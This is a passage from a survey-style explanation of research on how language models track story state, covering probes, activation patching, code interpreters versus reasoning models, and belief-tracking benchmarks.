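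The decoder succeeds because it can track the story on its own. It learns from the training stories that "Mary went to the garden" changes Mary's location, carries everything else forward, and applies a rule that Liu wrote. This is the division into T and F again, where the decoder's training provides T and a person provides the most important part of F. The first row is more informative about Qwen, because its decoder sees one sentence's activations at a time and has no memory of its own. That decoder located people correctly only 50.9% of the time. Qwen may still hold the rest of the state elsewhere, such as at other words, or in a form that a small probe can't read. Liu cautions that accurate decoding doesn't prove that a model maintains or uses the state.

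#### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by altering the activations that carry it and seeing whether the answer changes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, combined such interventions with probes on the boxes test. Their main model was Code Llama 13B, one of the models that code training had clearly improved.

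The analysis began with two sets of probes at the last word before the model's answer. One set tried to read where every object was. For objects mentioned in the story, it was right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. The other set tried to read only which objects were in the box the question asked about, and it was right close to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model had evidently worked out what was in that box but hadn't stored the contents of the others in a form the probes could read.

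Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model applies the operations one after another across its layers, the successive stages in which it processes each word. If it did, the contents of the box after the first operation should become readable in an earlier layer than its contents after the last. They found no such order. Their explanation is that the model gathers all the relevant pieces of the story at once when the question arrives. A Python program, in contrast, updates its variables at every line, whether or not anyone will ask about them.

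This method needs a way to handle removed objects. When an object leaves a box, the model seems to attach a "removed" mark to the object's name, which makes it less likely to mention that object later. A probe could read the mark at both the object's name and the box number, and somewhat better at the box number. Erasing the mark at the object's name made the model mention the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on the answer, so this intervention found no sign that the model used the information there.

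A mark on the object's name applies to every box. In the original test, each object exists only once, so removing it from every box gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail in situations the test doesn't include, and wrote 300 items for each of three such situations. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
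|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the story says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach and later puts it into a different box | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a bit unfair as a test, since a person might also assume the instruction was a mistake and remove the hat from Box 3. The other two have clear answers, and the larger model handled the third almost perfectly. Erasing the mark at a single layer corrected 66% of Code Llama's failures in the first situation and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

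These findings limit what we can infer from the gains in the boxes test. Code Llama 13B did better than its base model, but at least part of its method is a shortcut that happens to suit the test. An interpreter running `box_0.remove("pill")`, by contrast, would not affect the pill in Box 3. Code training may have made the shortcut more reliable without teaching the model to keep a story state.

#### Models that learn a systematic method

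Models can learn a more dependable method when researchers train them on tracking alone. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, gave small language models sequences of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and trained them to predict the order of the objects after each one. (This is a different Li from the one behind *Chain of Code*.)

The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one at a time, as in Wᵢ = U(Wᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ). Li and colleagues found no evidence of it. Instead, the models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on:

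```
a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ a₅ a₆ a₇ a₈
(a₁a₂) (a₃a₄) (a₅a₆) (a₇a₈)
(a₁a₂a₃a₄) (a₅a₆a₇a₈)
(a₁a₂a₃a₄a₅a₆a₇a₈)
```

This works because two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one, whatever the objects are. For example, swapping the first two cups on a table and then the last two always has the same combined effect. Each layer of the network can double the number of steps combined, so eight steps take three layers and 100 take about seven.

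Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the pairwise method to choose among the rest. Models without this step generally handled longer sequences better. With either method, accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then dropped sharply.

Li and colleagues supported this account with activation patching. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the prediction changed to match. Copying activations from the earlier steps stopped having any effect at layers consistent with the pairwise method. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but they warn that the true mechanism may be more complicated than either of their two descriptions.

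They leave open whether models use anything like this on stories in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found no step-by-step processing either, but the method they found is much cruder. They suspect this is because every operation in the boxes test names the object it affects. A model can then answer by looking up the sentences that mention the object. The same lookup would fail on the football story, because Mary's walk to the garden moves the ball but the sentence describing it doesn't mention the ball. Neither the boxes test nor Drożdż and Heilbron's printed stories include implied changes like this, so most of the evidence about tracking in plain English comes from tests without them.

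## Running code compared with long reasoning in words

Most of the natural-language results so far come from models that answered at once or wrote a short chain of thought. Developers now also train reasoning models, which write long reasoning in words before they answer. They use reinforcement learning on many problems whose answers a program can check, which makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A reasoning model has room to write down the story state after every sentence, so it may no longer need a program for that.

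*Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly. (A different Zhang wrote *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*.) Its method, CodeAdapt, gives an ordinary model an interpreter. Each message from the model can mix reasoning and Python. The interpreter runs the code and returns the output, and variables keep their values between messages. The model has up to ten messages and 16,000 tokens per problem.

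The model also gets two worked examples, which it produces itself from five practice problems per task:

1. It attempts each practice problem six times, with a second try if the answer isn't perfect.
2. The three best attempts at each problem go forward. Each one serves as the only worked example while the model solves the other four problems.
3. The two attempts that help most, taken from different problems, become the examples for the real test.

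Each task took 30 attempts and 60 trials, or 90 runs, not counting second tries. Preparing one model for all eight tasks cost less than $25. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues estimate that turning DeepSeek V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost about $300,000.

### Four pairs of models and eight tasks

Each pair consists of an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same developer. The table gives their average scores over all the test problems.

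| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Ordinary, chain of thought | Ordinary, CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 39.6 | 67.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking | 41.7 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | QwQ 32B | 29.4 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | Qwen 3 30B Thinking | 49.8 | 59.6 | 63.8 |

CodeAdapt beat the reasoning model in three of the four pairs. The largest gain was in the DeepSeek pair, where the score rose 12.5 points, from 54.7 to 67.2, which Zhang and colleagues report as a relative gain of 22.9%. More than half of the 918 problems come from two instruction-following tasks, so those tasks dominate these averages. Weighting all eight tasks equally shrinks the DeepSeek lead to 8 points but doesn't change the winner in any pair. Google had withdrawn the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that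 model was paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking, which is only a rough match.

The next table shows the four models' average score on each task. Scores are percentages correct, except for Creativity, which measures how different the chosen words are.

| Task | What the model has to do | Chain of thought | CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions about its answer | 35.2 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
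| Collie | Write text under constraints, such as fixed last words | 26.5 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| MuSR | Say where people in a story would look for objects | 56.2 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity | Name words as unlike one another as possible | 76.1 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Typos | Correct misspellings and change nothing else | 52.3 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown | Combine the numbers 1 to 10 to reach a target | 39.7 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
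| AIME | Solve competition mathematics problems | 35.0 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Zebra | Solve logic puzzles about who has which attribute | 51.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

The reasoning models scored higher on AIME in every pair, by 23 points on average. On Zebra, they were 4 to 8 points ahead in three pairs, but CodeAdapt's 20-point lead in the Gemini pair made the averages about equal.

The Zebra puzzles suit a program well. In one, three people stand in a line, and each has a different hobby, favourite film genre and sport. Qwen 3 wrote Python that tested all 216 possible arrangements against the clues. *PuzzlePlex* (2025), a separate test of puzzle solving, also found that code narrows the gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones. The top five were all reasoning models when models answered in words, but GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, was in the top three when they wrote programs.

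### What the interpreter contributes

The reasoning models had neither the interpreter nor the worked examples, so the table can't show which of these gave CodeAdapt its lead. Zhang and colleagues partly tested this by adding examples, selected in the same way, to chain-of-thought prompting without code. With all tasks weighted equally, the examples raised DeepSeek V3's average score from 44.7 to 50.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 47.6 to 53.5. Full CodeAdapt scored 70.1 with DeepSeek and 68.0 with Gemini.

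Without examples, the interpreter raised the average across the four models only from 46.6 to 48.3, and it lowered the score on all three language tasks. The models evidently needed examples of how to use it. CodeAdapt also includes a long list of advice, such as breaking problems into steps and checking every result, while the chain-of-thought prompt only asks the model to think step by step. No version of the experiment removes the interpreter but keeps the advice and the repeated messages.

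On MuSR, the story task, CodeAdapt beat the reasoning model in all four pairs, including by 18 points with DeepSeek. But Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of Gemini's transcripts and found that it rarely used code on these stories. Keeping the story state in a program can't explain a gain if the model hardly wrote any programs. With Gemini, CodeAdapt also led chain-of-thought prompting with examples by only 2.5 points on 59 stories, which is well within chance. With DeepSeek, it led by 17 points, but the transcript analysis covers only Gemini, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek used code.

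On other tasks, the code often checked the model's work. For example, DeepSeek V3 had to write a paragraph whose second sentence ended in "tumbling". In its first attempt, that sentence ended in "trees". A few lines of Python detected the mistake, and the model rewrote the sentence.

### What the two methods cost

CodeAdapt used fewer output tokens than the reasoning model in every pair, with reductions of 80.5% with Gemini, 53.6% with Qwen 2.5, 43.1% with DeepSeek and 10.3% with Qwen 3. It was also 16% to 48% faster. It was less accurate only in the Qwen 3 pair, where the token reduction was smallest.

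These figures count only what the model writes. With CodeAdapt, the model also reads two worked transcripts and, at each new message, the conversation so far. Providers generally charge for this input too, so the saving in money would be smaller. The comparison is still useful for choosing between the two systems, where accuracy and price mainly matter, and less so which component is responsible for the difference.

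### How far a written record holds up

The belief-tracking task in *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how long a model can keep track of a story state in words. People and objects move between rooms, and the model must say where one person believes an object is. The prompt tells the model to write, after each event, where the person and the object are, whether the person can see the object, and what the person now believes. This procedure resembles CoRRPUS's action functions, but the rules are in English and no interpreter runs them.

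The three levels have 100 stories each, with correct records of about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of records that were entirely correct.

| Model | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 71 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 45 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 76 | 59 | 7 |

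R1-Distill-Llama, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by R1, did worse than ordinary Llama on the short records and better on the longer ones. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

If a model makes independent errors at a constant rate, quadrupling the length of the record should reduce its accuracy to the fourth power of its original value. For Gemini that gives 0.71⁴, or about 25%, close to the 28% it scored. For GPT-4o it gives 0.77⁴, or about 35%, but GPT-4o got nothing right, so its error rate must have risen as the record grew. Ye and colleagues gave models a correct record of the earlier part and asked them to continue. The models still made more mistakes in the later quarters, which confirmed that length itself causes trouble.

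A score of zero overstates the failure in one respect, because a single mistake makes the whole record wrong even if the model then answers the question correctly.

### Beliefs in stories of 100 events

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) presents StorySim, a program that generates stories around a few fixed events. In the main version, eight characters move between connected rooms for 100 events, described in sentences such as "Bob enters room_4". Bob and Alice meet, Bob sees where Alice goes next, and Alice later moves again without his knowledge. The model must then say where Bob thinks Alice is or, in a harder version, where Bob thinks Charlie thinks she is.

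Twelve students averaged 96% on a sample of these questions. The 2026 revision of the paper tests newer models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 family. They all did much worse on the harder question than on a factual question with the same answer, such as where Alice went after the three were together. GPT-5.4 scored only 9 points higher than GPT-4, which is about three years older.

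Scores on familiar stories were misleading. GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100% on the classic story of Sally and Anne, but on random stories of the same length, five events, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%. Getachew and Saparov keep the length of their long stories fixed and vary how many events pass between the move a character sees and the one he misses. This had no consistent effect on accuracy. Adding more characters also made little difference to accuracy on belief questions.

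R1 often failed because it ran out of space while still reasoning. In the published transcript, it goes through the story event by event, concludes that Georgia has entered the same room twice, suggests that the story might contain a typing error, and starts checking again. The story doesn't contain the errors it reports. The transcript stops in the middle of event 54.

A short program could keep this record without rereading anything. The following example is an illustration and isn't from the paper:

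```python
where = {name: "hallway" for name in names}
last_seen = {}    # last_seen["Bob", "Alice"] is where Bob last saw Alice go

for person, place in events:
    for other in names:
        if other != person:
            if where[other] in (where[person], place):
                last_seen[other, person] = place
            if where[other] == place:
                last_seen[person, other] = place
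    where[person] = place
```

Most of the program encodes the rule about who sees what. A person would have to supply this rule or the model would have to work it out, as with the domain file in PDDL-Mind. Translating the sentences is trivial because they all have the same form. Getachew and Saparov didn't give any model an interpreter, so how much one would help is untested.

### Does more reasoning help with stories?

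*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and reasoning models on three tests of belief and other mental states. HiToM has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of emotions, desires and intentions. Each cell gives the ordinary model's accuracy first.

| Ordinary and reasoning model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
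|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without and with reasoning | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, without and with reasoning | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning helped slightly on ToMBench, hurt slightly on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex questions of this kind.

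Their output limit may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. They limited most models to 2,048 output tokens, roughly 8,000 characters of English. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so many of them probably stopped at the limit before R1 had given an answer. When Gong and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning. We would expect this rise if unfinished answers were the main problem.

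*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that reasoning models work through a character's point of view without being told to. The models also sometimes remark that a question is a classic false-belief test, so familiarity may inflate their scores.

### Training a model to write down the state

Long reasoning can leave out a clear record of the state. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations with different amounts of record-keeping. Some copies wrote the current equation after every step, others wrote it less often, and one wrote only the steps, such as "subtract 10 from both sides".

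Copies of the model that wrote the equation more often were more accurate and needed fewer training examples. The copy that wrote only the steps did no better than a model that answered immediately. Nadgir and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained the model to answer questions about a story. Their explanation is that a written state contains everything the next step needs, so the model can ignore the earlier text. In Wᵢ = U(Wᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ), the model needs only the previous state Wᵢ₋₁ and the new sentence Sᵢ.

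Relying on the last state means that a wrong step can spoil the answer. When steps in the model's reasoning were replaced with random ones 30% of the time, the copy that wrote the equation after every step got 190 answers right, while the copy that wrote no equations got 428. The first copy carried its mistakes forward, whereas the second had barely been using its written steps.

Larger reasoning models may already keep such a record without special training. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B see only the question and the most recent part of their own reasoning, less than a tenth of its usual length. Both kept at least 90% of their accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems and 65% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

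### Recent models with and without an interpreter

The clearest test of current reasoning models uses logic circuits. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) give a model part of a hidden formula and 32 rows of data, and ask for the next term. There are 220 possible answers. Each known term can flip a row's result between 0 and 1, so the model has to undo all those flips before it can learn anything about the next term from the data. The table gives the number of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both set to high reasoning effort.

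| Known terms | Sol, words only | Sol, with interpreter | Opus, words only | Opus, with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with an interpreter at 255 terms were server errors. Long reasoning changed where failure occurred but didn't prevent it. This agrees with the experiment by Tong and colleagues, in which running code helped but simulating it didn't.

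Koplow and colleagues also checked whether writing code or having several tries could explain the gain. They let two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models solve a step with code, then switched the interpreter off and asked for the next step. The models still had the working program in their context and could revise their answer three times, but they scored no better than chance.

The circuits are harder to track than most stories. One missed flip makes a row wrong for good, whereas some errors about a story disappear as it goes on. A circuit with 127 known terms and 32 rows also has about 4,000 term-and-row combinations to consider, while an average Task 2 story has about 22 sentences. Current models should therefore be able to follow much longer stories in words than these results might suggest. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that an interpreter lets a model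 reach solutions it would almost never write out in full, and supports this with tests on competition mathematics.

Switching off the interpreter can be an unfair test of reasoning in words. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model given extra training only on examples that used code. Without an interpreter, it still wrote a full Python program, invented the output, and reasoned from that output until it was repeating itself. Adding examples of reasoning in words to the training preserved the model's ability to work without tools. A comparison on stories would need a model trained on both kinds of examples, or the version without an interpreter would look worse than it should.
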